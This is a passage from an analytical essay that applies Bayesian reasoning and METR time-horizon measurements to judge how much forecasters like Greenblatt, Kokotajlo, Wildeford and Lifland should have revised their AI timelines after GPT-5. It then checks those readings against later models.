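| Stalled | 25% | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 24.5% |

Her new forecast is 0.01 × 70% + 0.745 × 20% + 0.245 × 5%, or about 17%, which is seven percentage points lower than before GPT-5's launch.

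Nearly all of the fall comes from the very fast hypothesis, which contributed 10.5 points to the old forecast and contributes less than one to the new one. The steady hypothesis contributes about three points more than before because it is now more probable, and the stalled hypothesis's contribution hardly changes. She has lengthened her timeline because she has almost ruled out very fast progress, not because she has found signs of a stall.

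The measurement should change the odds of a stall only a little, since its likelihood ratio for stalled against steady progress is 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.8. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that METR's error bars for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second model came out 15 months later and was obviously better. This complaint overstates the problem a little, because the errors partly cancel out when the models are compared.

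### Which assumptions matter

The spread of 0.5 is a judgement. METR's error bars, about a factor of two in each direction, correspond to a spread of about 0.35. One company's model can also be better or worse than the general pace of progress would suggest. If this variation adds another 0.35, the two combine to about 0.5. Wildeford's 90% interval for GPT-5 implies a total spread of about 0.35, so 0.5 is somewhat cautious.

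The choice of spread makes little difference. The forecast still falls to 17% with a spread of 0.35 and to 18% with 0.7. The horizon expected under the very fast hypothesis is so far from the measured one that the hypothesis loses most of its probability either way.

The prior probability of very fast progress matters much more. The next table varies it and keeps the ratio between the other two hypotheses' prior probabilities fixed.

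| Prior probability of very fast progress | Forecast before GPT-5 | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.6% | 16.3% |
| 5% | 18% | 16% |
| 15% | 24% | 17% |
| 30% | 32% | 18% |

Someone who gave very fast progress a 30% chance should have lowered their forecast by 14 percentage points, while someone who had already dismissed very fast progress should have raised theirs slightly, because the result is more likely under steady progress than under a stall. The same result can therefore justify a large cut, a small cut or an increase. The four forecasts also end up close together, so a forecaster who made a large cut was not necessarily more pessimistic afterwards than one who barely changed their forecast.

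### The same calculation with METR's later figures

METR's larger task set, TH1.1, raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes and o3's to 121. The steady hypothesis now predicts 175 to 230 minutes and the stalled one 121. Leaving the very fast hypothesis at eight hours gives:

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood if very fast | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Likelihood if steady | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Likelihood if stalled | 0.75 | 0.52 |
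| Forecast before GPT-5 | 24% | 24% |
| Forecast after GPT-5 | 17% | 20% |

The fall shrinks from about seven points to less than four. An eight-hour horizon is now closer to what METR measured, and a stall looks less likely.

Perhaps the predicted eight hours should rise too, since o3's horizon was 29% longer on the new tasks than on the old ones. Raising the prediction by 29%, to a little over ten hours, gives a forecast of 18%. METR's March 2026 correction moves the forecast in the same direction. If it shortened GPT-5's horizon by 20%, the most it shortened any recent model's, and nothing else changed, the forecast would return to about 17%.

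Even with the priors fixed, reasonable treatments of METR's data give results from 17% to 20%, so the effect ranges from four to seven percentage points. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates, ahead of the choice of statistical model.

### Adding the commercial explanation

The calculation so far assumes that GPT-5 was roughly the best model OpenAI could have released. The company's costs and deadlines are reasons to doubt that. The simplest way to allow for them is to go back to the cruder observation that GPT-5 was not a leap.

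Suppose that when progress is very fast, a flagship launch fails to show a leap 20% of the time, and that otherwise it fails to show one 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio for "no leap" is 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. Now suppose that in half of all such launches, commercial pressures would prevent a leap however good the company's research was. The other half work as before, so the two probabilities become

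- very fast: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6
- otherwise: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975

and the ratio rises to 0.62. The launch is now much weaker evidence. Here is the effect on the original forecast of 24%, for different views of how often commerce would hide a leap:

| Share of launches where commerce rules out a leap | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after "no leap" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 18% |
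| A quarter | 0.42 | 19% |
| Half | 0.62 | 21% |
| Nine in ten | 0.92 | 23% |

The same allowance can be applied to the calculation that uses METR's horizon. If half of all launches would produce a model that looks like steady progress even when progress is very fast, the likelihood under the very-fast hypothesis rises from 0.05 to 0.5, and the forecast again falls to 21% instead of 17%.

On these numbers, the commercial explanation therefore cuts the revision by more than half, but it removes the revision completely only for someone who is certain that OpenAI could not have shown a leap. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI needed to pull ahead of Google and Anthropic. The share of launches in which commerce rules out a leap may also depend on the pace of progress. If AI were improving very fast, OpenAI's rivals would probably be improving too, and holding back would be riskier. Suppose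 the share is 30% if progress is very fast and 50% otherwise. The ratio would then be 0.45, between the two extremes.

Commercial pressures don't weaken the evidence from a leap. A company can hide a breakthrough by selling a small model, but it can't easily fake one. If these pressures keep half of all launches from showing a leap, leaps become half as common under every hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio for a leap stays at 16 to 1.

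### Conservation of expected evidence

A forecaster might hope to avoid all this by deciding that a leap would have been important news while its absence was no news at all. Probability theory doesn't allow it, because the possible revisions have to balance. Yudkowsky named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. (Statisticians know it as the law of total expectation, as LessWrong's reference entry on *Conservation of Expected Evidence* notes.) For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

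P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of an accused woman's guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, because witches try to seem virtuous. Fear in prison showed guilt, and so did calm. Spee had met enough of the accused to see that all behaviour led to the same verdict, but someone who followed a single trial would have heard only one of the arguments, and it might have sounded reasonable.

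A launch has only one outcome, so we can see what people concluded from a modest GPT-5 but have to guess what they would have concluded from an impressive one. Someone who would have taken a large improvement as proof that transformative AI was close, and took the lack of one as proof that the companies were hiding something, learned nothing from the launch.

In the example without commercial pressures, the forecaster expects no leap with a probability of about 84%. If there is none, her forecast falls by 6 points, to 18%. If there is one, it rises by 32 points, to 56%. The two balance, since 0.84 × 6 and 0.16 × 32 are both about 5. In general, if a leap has probability *p* and would raise the forecast by *r* points, its absence must lower the forecast by

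*r* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

With *r* at 32 and *p* at 16%, this gives the 6-point drop. If she had thought a leap only 5% likely, its absence should have lowered her estimate by less than 2 points. So anyone who would have shortened their timeline after a leap had to lengthen it somewhat without one, but only slightly if they had thought a leap unlikely.

In May 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to people's fear of AI, rather than to their timelines. He noticed that people became much more worried with each new model, even when they had expected it to be good, and argued that anyone who sees this coming should already be more worried. He also explained that, contrary to a common misreading, the rule allows people to predict the direction of a revision, provided that the changes they expect average out to zero. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect the newspaper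 to increase her confidence slightly, because that likely small increase is balanced by a 1% chance of a large drop.

A forecaster who believes in steady progress should therefore expect most launches to lengthen her timeline a little. Her timeline won't keep lengthening indefinitely, because each launch without a leap reduces the probability she gives to very fast progress, and the next launch then has less effect. The first such launch lowers that probability from 15% to under 4%, so a second independent one would lower her forecast by only another 1.5 percentage points.

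Carlsmith also wrote that nobody should think there is more than a one in *x* chance that their probability will later be multiplied by *x*. In the example, a leap multiplies the forecast by about 2.3, from 24% to 56%, so a forecaster starting at 24% would be inconsistent if they gave a leap more than about a 43% chance.

The rule can also expose an overreaction. Suppose someone started at 24%, thought a modest GPT-5 was 84% likely, and halved her forecast to 12% when it arrived. That is consistent only if she would have raised her forecast to about 85% had GPT-5 been a major advance. If she would not have gone that high, she either lowered her forecast too much or never really believed her own 84%. Carlsmith described something similar in himself, when models he had expected in the abstract still surprised him once he used them. He said his gut had failed to use information that his head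 already had.

### Why an on-trend result affects both early and late dates

An on-trend result is evidence against both very fast progress and a stall. Full automation in the next few years mostly depends on very fast progress, while full automation many decades away, or never, mostly depends on a stall. The result should therefore move some probability from both ends of a timeline towards the middle.

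We can see this by adding a later date to the example. Suppose the chance that full automation does not happen before 2045 is 5% if progress is very fast, 10% if it is steady and 60% if it has stalled.

| | Before 2029 | 2029 to 2044 | 2045 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-5 | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| After GPT-5, with TH1 | 17% | 61% | 22% |
| After GPT-5, with TH1.1 | 20% | 62% | 18% |

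With TH1.1, the early and late ends of the forecast each lose about four percentage points. With the figures available in August 2025, only the early end shrinks, because steady progress and a stall were hard to tell apart in METR's first measurement. Someone who lengthened a timeline that month was right to take probability away from the next few years, but should have moved most of it to the years before 2050, since there was no good reason to add it to the second half of the century.

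Greenblatt made the argument about late dates qualitatively. He thought that a horizon on or somewhat above trend in 2025 was evidence that fairly fast progress would continue for longer, and evidence against AI having begun to level off shortly after GPT-4. He saw a reasonable case for raising the chance of full automation by 2033 on this basis, but judged that the year's other evidence outweighed it.

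A reader of Wildeford's article argued that a launch that was on trend should leave the average expected date unchanged but reduce the uncertainty around it. Timelines usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the average later than the median. Reducing the uncertainty brings the two closer together, so the median should move later.

Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 2, 6, 8, 12 or 32 years. The average is 12 years and the median is 8. If a steady result narrows the dates to 6, 8, 10, 14 and 22 years, the average stays at 12 but the median rises to 10. The forecaster has become more certain about the pace of AI, but if she reports only the median, she will seem to have become more pessimistic about it.

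The argument is weak where it assumes that the average date stays the same. Conservation of expected evidence requires this only when averaging over all the results METR might have got, so any single result can move the date. An on-trend result may cut the late tail by more than the early one, which would make the average date earlier. And if someone gives any probability to "never", her timeline has no finite average. The reader thought the effect might be very small, but it is still a good reason to compare whole timelines where possible, and not just medians.

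### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count one fact several times. METR's horizon, the modest coding scores, the testers' lukewarm verdicts and the newspaper columns all described the same model. If OpenAI chose to build a small model for business reasons, that one choice would have made all four modest. Applying the likelihood ratio of 0.62 once lowers the example forecast from 24% to 21%, while applying it four times, as if the four were independent, lowers it to 17%. Using the measured horizon and then adding "no leap" as further evidence would also count the same fact twice.

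It is also easy to count earlier news twice. When a reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into a single model, he replied on Redwood Research's blog that most of his revision did not come from GPT-5. The release had prompted him to write up what he had learned during 2025. He said a more accurate title might have been "my timeline updates from 2025 as of GPT-5". Anyone who attributed his whole revision to GPT-5, and then revised their own forecast again for the disappointing models of the spring, would have counted those models twice.

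Another error is to treat the public mood as a measurement. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the mood on X was mostly disappointment before its writer had access to the model, and that some people were already lengthening their timelines. If our forecaster had relied on that mood and decided that GPT-5 was no better than o3, she would have entered 94 minutes in the calculation instead of 138. People's expectations would then have lowered her forecast by an extra three points, to 14%.

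The most damaging error is choosing the hypotheses after seeing the result. Suppose an enthusiast decides in September that "very fast" had only ever meant a horizon of three hours. METR's measurement of 138 minutes is close enough to three hours that the forecast stays at 24%. But the 70% chance of automation by 2029 made sense only because an eight-hour horizon would have been extraordinary, so it can't carry over to a hypothesis that predicts an ordinary result. A sceptic can make the same error in the other direction by claiming that steady progress should have produced six hours. The stalled hypothesis then becomes the most probable of the three, and the forecast falls to 12%.

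This objection also applies to the example, because Greenblatt published the eight-hour figure after the launch. His threshold before the launch for a jump far above trend was six hours. Using six hours raises the likelihood for the very fast hypothesis from 0.05 to 0.16, and the forecast falls to 18% instead of 17%.

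## What forecasters changed, and whether the changes were justified

Several forecasters gave AI timelines both before and after the launch of GPT-5, so we can compare their changes with what Bayes' rule recommends. How much a forecaster should have changed depends mostly on whether they had given very fast progress a serious chance beforehand and whether they had already counted the same evidence, such as the disappointing models of the spring. Forecasters who had thought very fast progress unlikely had little to revise.

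Besides Greenblatt and Wildeford, the best-documented cases are Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their past estimates and the reasons they gave.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Earlier | Later | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Chance of full automation of AI R&D by the start of 2029 | 25% (January 2025) | 15% (August) | No very fast progress in 2025 |
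| Greenblatt | The same by the start of 2033 | 50% (January 2025) | 45% (August) | No very fast progress in 2025 |
| Kokotajlo | Median date for AGI | 2028 (April 2025) | End of 2029 (August) | Agreement with Greenblatt's analysis |
| Wildeford | Median date for AGI | 2033 | 2033 (August) | GPT-5 was on trend |
| Lifland | Median date for AGI | 2031 (April 2025) | 2033 (July) | Corrections to a forecasting model |

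Wildeford was the only one who rested his conclusion mainly on GPT-5, and he left his median where it was.

### What Greenblatt's numbers imply

Greenblatt lowered his forecast of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, which took the odds from 0.333 to about 0.176. The new odds are 0.53 times the old ones, so he treated the evidence as about half as likely if full automation arrives by then than if it doesn't. His revision for the start of 2033 was much weaker, with the odds falling from 1 to 0.82.

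Subtracting his forecast for the earlier date from his forecast for the later one gives his chances for the years in between:

| When full automation arrives | January 2025 | August 2025 | August ÷ January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

He moved half of the ten percentage points he took from the early years to the next four years. If he had thought the evidence equally likely whichever date from 2029 onwards turned out to be right, his forecast for 2033 would have fallen to 43%. His actual forecast was 45%, which fits his view that steady progress in 2025 was a reason to expect fairly fast progress to continue. But the difference could be rounding, since he gave his forecasts in steps of five points.

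Greenblatt reached his dates by extrapolating METR's time horizons. On Redwood Research's blog he predicted a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, slower than the 135 days he had estimated for 2025 so far but faster than the historical 210. He was most interested in when models would reach an 80% horizon of one month, because he thought AI might then begin to speed up AI research substantially. A working month is about 167 hours, or 400 times GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Multiplying by 400 takes about 8.6 doublings, and

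8.6 doublings × 170 days ≈ 4 years

That puts the one-month horizon in the second half of 2029. Greenblatt then expected about two more years before AI could do all of a company's research engineering, even with AI helping. Automating the rest of AI R&D might take another three to eighteen months. These central guesses add up to a date between late 2031 and early 2033. His 45% chance by the start of 2033 implies a slightly later median, so he left some room for delay. One possible cause of delay was that companies would probably have to slow the growth of their computing power towards the end of the decade.

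Full automation by the start of 2029 would require faster progress at every step. Greenblatt gave models a 25% chance of reaching the one-month horizon by the start of 2028, which would take an average doubling time of 96 days. AI would then have to complete both remaining steps within a year, which he thought unlikely. If "unlikely" means less than half, this route accounts for less than 13 percentage points of the 15% chance he gave full automation by the start of 2029. The rest must come from other routes, and he wrote that most scenarios with full automation before 2028 now seemed to need a large breakthrough. An on-trend GPT-5 is weak evidence about whether a breakthrough will happen, so it could not have pushed his forecast close to zero.

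### How much of it was due to GPT-5

Greenblatt passes the first test. He had several reasons to take very fast progress seriously at the start of 2025. Companies were still using little compute for reinforcement learning and could quickly use much more. OpenAI did not seem to have tried hard to train its models on long programming tasks. Some large pre-training runs might also have failed for accidental reasons that later runs would avoid. He never published a probability for very fast progress, but he wrote in August that he had found it "pretty plausible". In the worked example, multiplying the odds by 0.53 requires a prior probability of about 23%, which is a fair reading of "pretty plausible".

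The second test is harder to apply because much of the evidence came before the launch. A few weeks earlier, Greenblatt had noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were somewhat weaker than very fast progress would have produced, and that larger pre-training runs had not yet led to much better models. He also noted that OpenAI had released nothing substantially better at software engineering in the seven months since it announced o3. He worried that he had not changed his timeline enough in response to these results, so he planned to reassess it once GPT-5 was out.

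Comparing January with August avoids double counting, because he started from a forecast he made before any of the year's evidence came in and counted all of that evidence once.

Greenblatt did not say what his forecast was on 6 August, so GPT-5's exact share of the revision is unknown. But he told a reader on Redwood Research's blog that most of the revision did not come from GPT-5, which gives a rough upper limit. The whole revision multiplied his odds by 0.53, which is equivalent to two equal revisions that each multiply them by about 0.73. If GPT-5 were responsible for the second of these, it would have lowered his forecast from about 19.5% to 15%. Since he attributed less than half of the revision to GPT-5, the launch probably lowered his forecast by less than five percentage points.

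A cut of that size was reasonable given the evidence available in August. The illustrative forecaster, who started at 24% and used METR's first measurement, lowered their estimate by seven percentage points, or by three after allowing for a good chance that commercial pressures would have hidden a leap. Greenblatt could not have known that METR's re-measurement in January 2026 would justify a slightly smaller cut.

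His five-point cut for 2033 is more debatable, since he also saw a case for raising that forecast. Whether the cut was right depends on how much of his original 50% relied on very fast progress, which is difficult to check because he didn't publish that breakdown.

### When one forecaster learns from another

In August 2025, after talking with Greenblatt about timelines, Kokotajlo announced a new median. He recommended Greenblatt's analysis and said he agreed with its direction, though his own median was the end of 2029. His earlier median was 2028, which the AI Futures Project reads as the middle of the year, so he had moved it about 18 months later. The middle of 2028 was then just under three years away, so the change lengthened the expected wait by about half.

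Few people had given very fast progress more weight than Kokotajlo. His median forecast was 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, and *AI 2027* described an intelligence explosion beginning in 2027. A large revision was therefore reasonable for him, though it would not have been for someone who had expected AGI in the 2040s.

It is less clear whether he had already counted some of the evidence. In February 2025 he had moved his median from 2027 to 2028. He said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic that there is a large gap between scoring well on benchmarks and doing the real work. But he added that events such as "the pretraining slowdown" had probably shaped his intuitions. If weak returns from pre-training also influenced him in August, he may have counted them twice. His published remarks are too short to show whether he did.

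Other people's accounts of Kokotajlo's reasons are not a good substitute for his own. On the page for the Manifold prediction market *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?*, a trader assumed that GPT-4.5 had already caused him to move his dates. Kokotajlo himself said in February that the main cause was an argument, not an AI model.

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also did not lengthen their timelines independently. Both were responding to the same METR results, and Greenblatt had partly persuaded Kokotajlo. It is reasonable to learn from a colleague who has thought carefully about the evidence, but an observer who lengthens a timeline once for each of them counts Greenblatt's reasoning twice.

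The two still disagreed by several years after their conversation. Greenblatt's median for full automation of AI R&D was early 2033, while Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which sounds at least as demanding, was the end of 2029. Greenblatt traced most of the gap to two questions.

- *Will the doubling time itself shrink?* He gave a 10% to 15% chance that this would make horizons double twice as fast as his 170-day estimate, on average, before they reached a month. Kokotajlo's figure was about 35%. At one doubling every 85 days, the one-month horizon would arrive in about August 2027 instead of 2029.
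- *How much work remains after that?* Greenblatt thought the step from month-long benchmark tasks to the automation of research engineering would probably take more than a year, and Kokotajlo expected a smaller gap.

GPT-5 could do little to settle either question. Growth can look ordinary before it speeds up, so an on-trend result in August 2025 did not rule out a later speed-up. Greenblatt's main argument against an early speed-up was that an ordinary exponential already fitted the data well. He also thought that people need different skills for tasks lasting several months than for day-long ones, and that AI would acquire fully general skills only at even longer tasks than people do. The second question is about work that METR's tasks don't cover.

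Kokotajlo's median kept moving later, to "around 2030" in November 2025 and to December 2030 in January 2026. In November he explained that events were going somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. His median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, but about one and a half of those years came before the end of August, so GPT-5 can't explain the entire change.

### A median that stayed at 2033

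Wildeford kept his median forecast for AGI at 2033, writing that GPT-5 had confirmed the existing trends and that AI was moving "exactly as fast as I thought before". In the same article, he said the release was strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning could bring extremely rapid progress. This can look inconsistent, because ruling out a fast route to AGI should make its expected arrival later.

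How much later his median moves depends on how likely he had thought very fast progress was. Suppose he had given it a 10% chance, was sure it would bring AGI before his median date, and considered GPT-5's result one-twentieth as likely under that hypothesis as under the others. His chance of AGI by 2033 would fall from 50% to 45%. If he had given very fast progress only a 2% chance, his chance of AGI by 2033 would fall to 49%, and his median would still be 2033 if he reports whole years.

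The evidence against a stall could also offset the loss. In the 10% case, Wildeford's median would not change if GPT-5's result was about a fifth less likely in worlds where AGI comes after 2033 than in worlds where ordinary progress brings it sooner. A difference of a fifth seems a little too large given how poorly METR's first measurement distinguished steady progress from a stall, but Wildeford was also relying on other benchmarks. His conclusion is therefore consistent if he had given very fast progress little weight, or if he thought GPT-5 had made both very early and very late dates less likely.

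A median can stay the same despite a change like this. Greenblatt has argued that the difference between a 6-year and a 15-year median matters less for deciding what to do than a large change in the chance of full automation within three years. By that standard, the most useful part of Wildeford's article was his remark about very rapid progress, but he didn't quantify it.

Wildeford also mentioned evidence that pointed the other way. Projections at the start of 2025 put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at about $17 billion by the end of the year, but in August he forecast $32 billion. Revenue is a poor measure of how capable the models are, but it helps companies pay for more computing power. Anyone who revised a timeline to reflect the whole of 2025 should have counted this revenue growth as well as the disappointing models.

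### Revisions with other causes

GPT-5 did not cause the change in Lifland's AGI forecast, though it would be easy to assume so from the timing. His median was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in November, and GPT-5's disappointing launch came between those two forecasts.

But Lifland had moved his median to 2033 in July, before OpenAI released GPT-5. According to the AI Futures Project, he did so because of corrections to the model behind *AI 2027* and "downlift", which probably refers to METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers. He made the second two-year change in November because of early results from a new forecasting model. He did not list GPT-5 as a reason for either change.

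Correcting a model is a good reason to change a forecast, but the correction is not new evidence about how fast AI is improving. If someone finds a mistake in July in a calculation made in April, the answer was already wrong in April. The correction gives other forecasters a reason to change their forecasts only if they relied on the same calculation.

The group's later model also changed its timelines. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin explained that the first version had overlooked how AI improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Accounting for this moved the timelines back by one to two years, about as much as Kokotajlo's whole revision in August.

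Some news reports also misstated the changes. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the *most likely* year for a milestone in the old forecast with the *median* year in a new one. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so this comparison shows a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. Some articles also presented the new model's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's assumptions.

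Wiblin was trying to explain why so many people's timelines lengthened during 2025, his own outlook included. His main reasons would have applied whatever OpenAI had released in August:

- People had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also become good at messier work, such as booking a flight or organising an event. This mostly didn't happen. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that it had lengthened his timeline, because he had seen this kind of transfer as one possible route to very rapid progress.
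- More than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer. Companies could afford to go from almost no thinking time to a minute, but they did not have enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred for ordinary questions.
- Reinforcement learning used a great deal of computing power for what it taught. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right. Wiblin cited an estimate by Toby Ord that this training might be a million times less efficient than pre-training.

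The point about thinking time is especially relevant to METR's results. Wiblin said that some AI agents now cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer. A forecaster could therefore accept that GPT-5 was on trend and still lengthen her timeline, because she had learned that the trend was becoming too expensive to continue. She would be responding to evidence about costs, so a more impressive GPT-5 would not necessarily have changed her forecast.

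Wiblin was not confident in this explanation, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an older method gave diminishing returns. He was more certain in rejecting the popular story that GPT-5 had been a massive failure and had shown that progress had more or less stopped, which he called "clearly completely misguided".

### What the crowd did around 7 August

Forecasting sites might seem to offer a cleaner test, because people can change their predictions every day. One long-running question about AGI comes from Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the site Metaculus, where about 1,800 people had made forecasts by the autumn of 2025. Their combined median has moved as follows:

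| Date | Median for the first general AI system |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 |
| July 2025 | 2033 |
| About 11 October 2025 | October 2033 |
| About 29 October 2025 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 |

Wiblin gave the first and last figures. The July figure comes from the reference page *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, and the late October figure comes from a related Metaculus page by Anthony (2020).

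Over the whole year the median moved 28 months later. It had already reached 2033 in July, so at least 18 months of that shift came before GPT-5's launch. Between July and mid-October the median moved at most nine months later, whether because of GPT-5 or anything else, and it may not have moved at all. It then moved four months earlier in less than three weeks in October, so a change of a few months may mean very little.

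The crowd was also very uncertain in late October, when the middle half of its probability stretched from October 2028 to June 2045. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, found that in the year to February 2026 the 25% date moved from 2027 to 2029 and the 50% date from 2031 to 2033. Forecasters were right to move the early date as well as the middle one if events in 2025 had made very fast progress less likely.

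The question is not ideal for judging a chatbot, because it requires general robotic abilities as well as intellectual ones. Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, but its history around the launch is even less clear. In July the median forecast was somewhere in 2027, and in October it was 15 August 2027. Two copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) give medians of 2 May 2027, when 1,663 people had made forecasts, and 16 April 2027, when 1,675 had, but the copies are undated, so neither can show an effect of GPT-5.

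Experienced forecasters had been moving away from early dates for months before the launch, and none of these figures is evidence that the launch made them abandon those dates.

### The claim that AGI was no longer close

Some people in politics went much further than the forecasters. Sriram Krishnan, a White House official, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied in September 2025 that GPT-5 could not prove that. It was only a small improvement on o3, but was on trend and far better than GPT-4. Even if it had fallen short, one disappointing model from one company would not have shown that major progress was years away.

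Mowshowitz accepted that Krishnan had a point if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. GPT-5 was good evidence about what OpenAI would release soon, but much weaker evidence about 2030, because the company would have years to try other methods by then. The definition of "imminent" also matters when reading Greenblatt's newly lowered forecasts. His 15% for the start of 2029 is too high to call the idea disproved, and his 45% for the start of 2033 is almost an even bet.

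Mowshowitz made the same point by imagining someone who heard warnings of a great-power war in 1906 and dismissed them in 1911 because no war had come. Five years without war did not disprove the warnings, but they were still some evidence. Anyone who had expected war within two years should have admitted by 1911 that they were wrong about the date. Likewise, someone who had expected AGI in 2025 should have revised their forecast more after GPT-5 than someone who expected it around 2033.

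Mowshowitz also reported that Marcus, the launch's best-known critic, thought 2029 "awfully unlikely" for AGI and expected it in roughly 8 to 15 years, or about 2033 to 2040. The early end of that range matches the median forecast of Wildeford, who thought GPT-5 was exactly on trend. A politician who had read only Marcus's articles about the launch could easily have thought the two men's forecasts were decades apart.

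Marcus had never given very fast progress much weight, so he had almost nothing to revise. He could fairly say that he had expected the result. Because it was more likely on his view than on the most optimistic ones, people with very early dates had reason to move them towards his. But it didn't justify Marcus moving his own dates much later, or someone who already agreed with him deciding that AGI was no longer worth planning for.

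### Why the same result justified different revisions

Forecasters who agree about the pace of progress can still disagree about what it leads to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but that differences in predicted scores were not the only source of disagreement. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, differ mainly over how well benchmark scores indicate progress towards AGI.

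A second forecaster in the worked example might start with the same probabilities of 15% for very fast progress, 60% for steady progress and 25% for a stall. She thinks high scores on programming tasks are weak evidence about the rest of AI research, so she gives full automation by 2029 a chance of 8% if progress is very fast, 5% if it is steady and 4% if it stalls. Her forecast is 5.2% before GPT-5 and 4.8% after METR's first measurement. It hardly changes, even though she has learned exactly as much about the pace of progress as the forecaster whose estimate fell from 24% to 17%.

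Differences in what people already know can have the same effect. Someone who read every METR result in the spring had less to learn in August than someone who had last thought about timelines when OpenAI demonstrated o3. The second person could rightly revise their timelines much more on the day of the launch, provided they understood that the revision reflected eight months of news.

One reader of Redwood Research's article made a change that is harder to defend, saying the launch had *shortened* their timeline. They argued that OpenAI's modest step had left the race open, which would encourage companies such as Meta to spend far more than if the winner had seemed certain. This might well increase investment. But under conservation of expected evidence, the reader's timeline would have had to lengthen if GPT-5 had been an enormous leap. It is hard to believe that the lost investment would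 have outweighed the leap itself.

Anthropic is a more important case because its public forecast had one of the earliest arrival dates, and the company did not change it. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which would match the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view. A date that early depended heavily on very fast progress, so GPT-5 should have changed Anthropic's forecast more than almost any other.

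Anthropic had information that outsiders lacked, including the results of its own unreleased models. Such private evidence could have offset the evidence from GPT-5, but only if it was strong. In the worked example, METR's first measurement favours steady progress over very fast progress by about 19 to 1, so Anthropic would have needed evidence favouring very fast progress by the same margin to keep its forecast unchanged. With METR's later measurement, it would have needed a margin of less than 4 to 1, which a company with a much better model in development might plausibly have had.

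## Testing the August 2025 readings against later models

Nobody can score a forecast about 2029 yet, but each reading of GPT-5 also implied something about the next year's models, which now exist. If progress had plateaued, the best time horizon should have stayed close to GPT-5's. If progress had continued steadily, the time horizon should have kept doubling, every 170 days if Greenblatt was right or every 212 days if the six-year trend held. If OpenAI had paused pre-training only temporarily, as Epoch AI believed, GPT-6 should have used more training compute than GPT-4.5.

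### Time horizons up to February 2026

The first result supported the pessimists' reading. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 45 minutes. That was only 20% longer than the horizon of GPT-5, released 104 days earlier, which implies a doubling time of nearly 13 months.

Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured its horizon at 289 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds to 4 hours 50 minutes. This was more than twice GPT-5's horizon and implied a doubling time of 101 days, compared with 13 months for the earlier model.

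This leap shrank when METR moved to its larger task set. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes, but its estimate for GPT-5 rose by much more, to 214 minutes, so the doubling time between them lengthened to 188 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's later figures for Opus 4.5 and two newer models. The table gives horizons in hours and compares these figures with four predictions, all starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes.

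| Model | Days after GPT-5 | Plateau | Doubling every 212 days | Every 170 days | Every 122 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 126 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 182 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 12.0 |

The predictions are probably a little too high, because the measured figures seem to include METR's March 2026 correction and GPT-5's starting figure does not.

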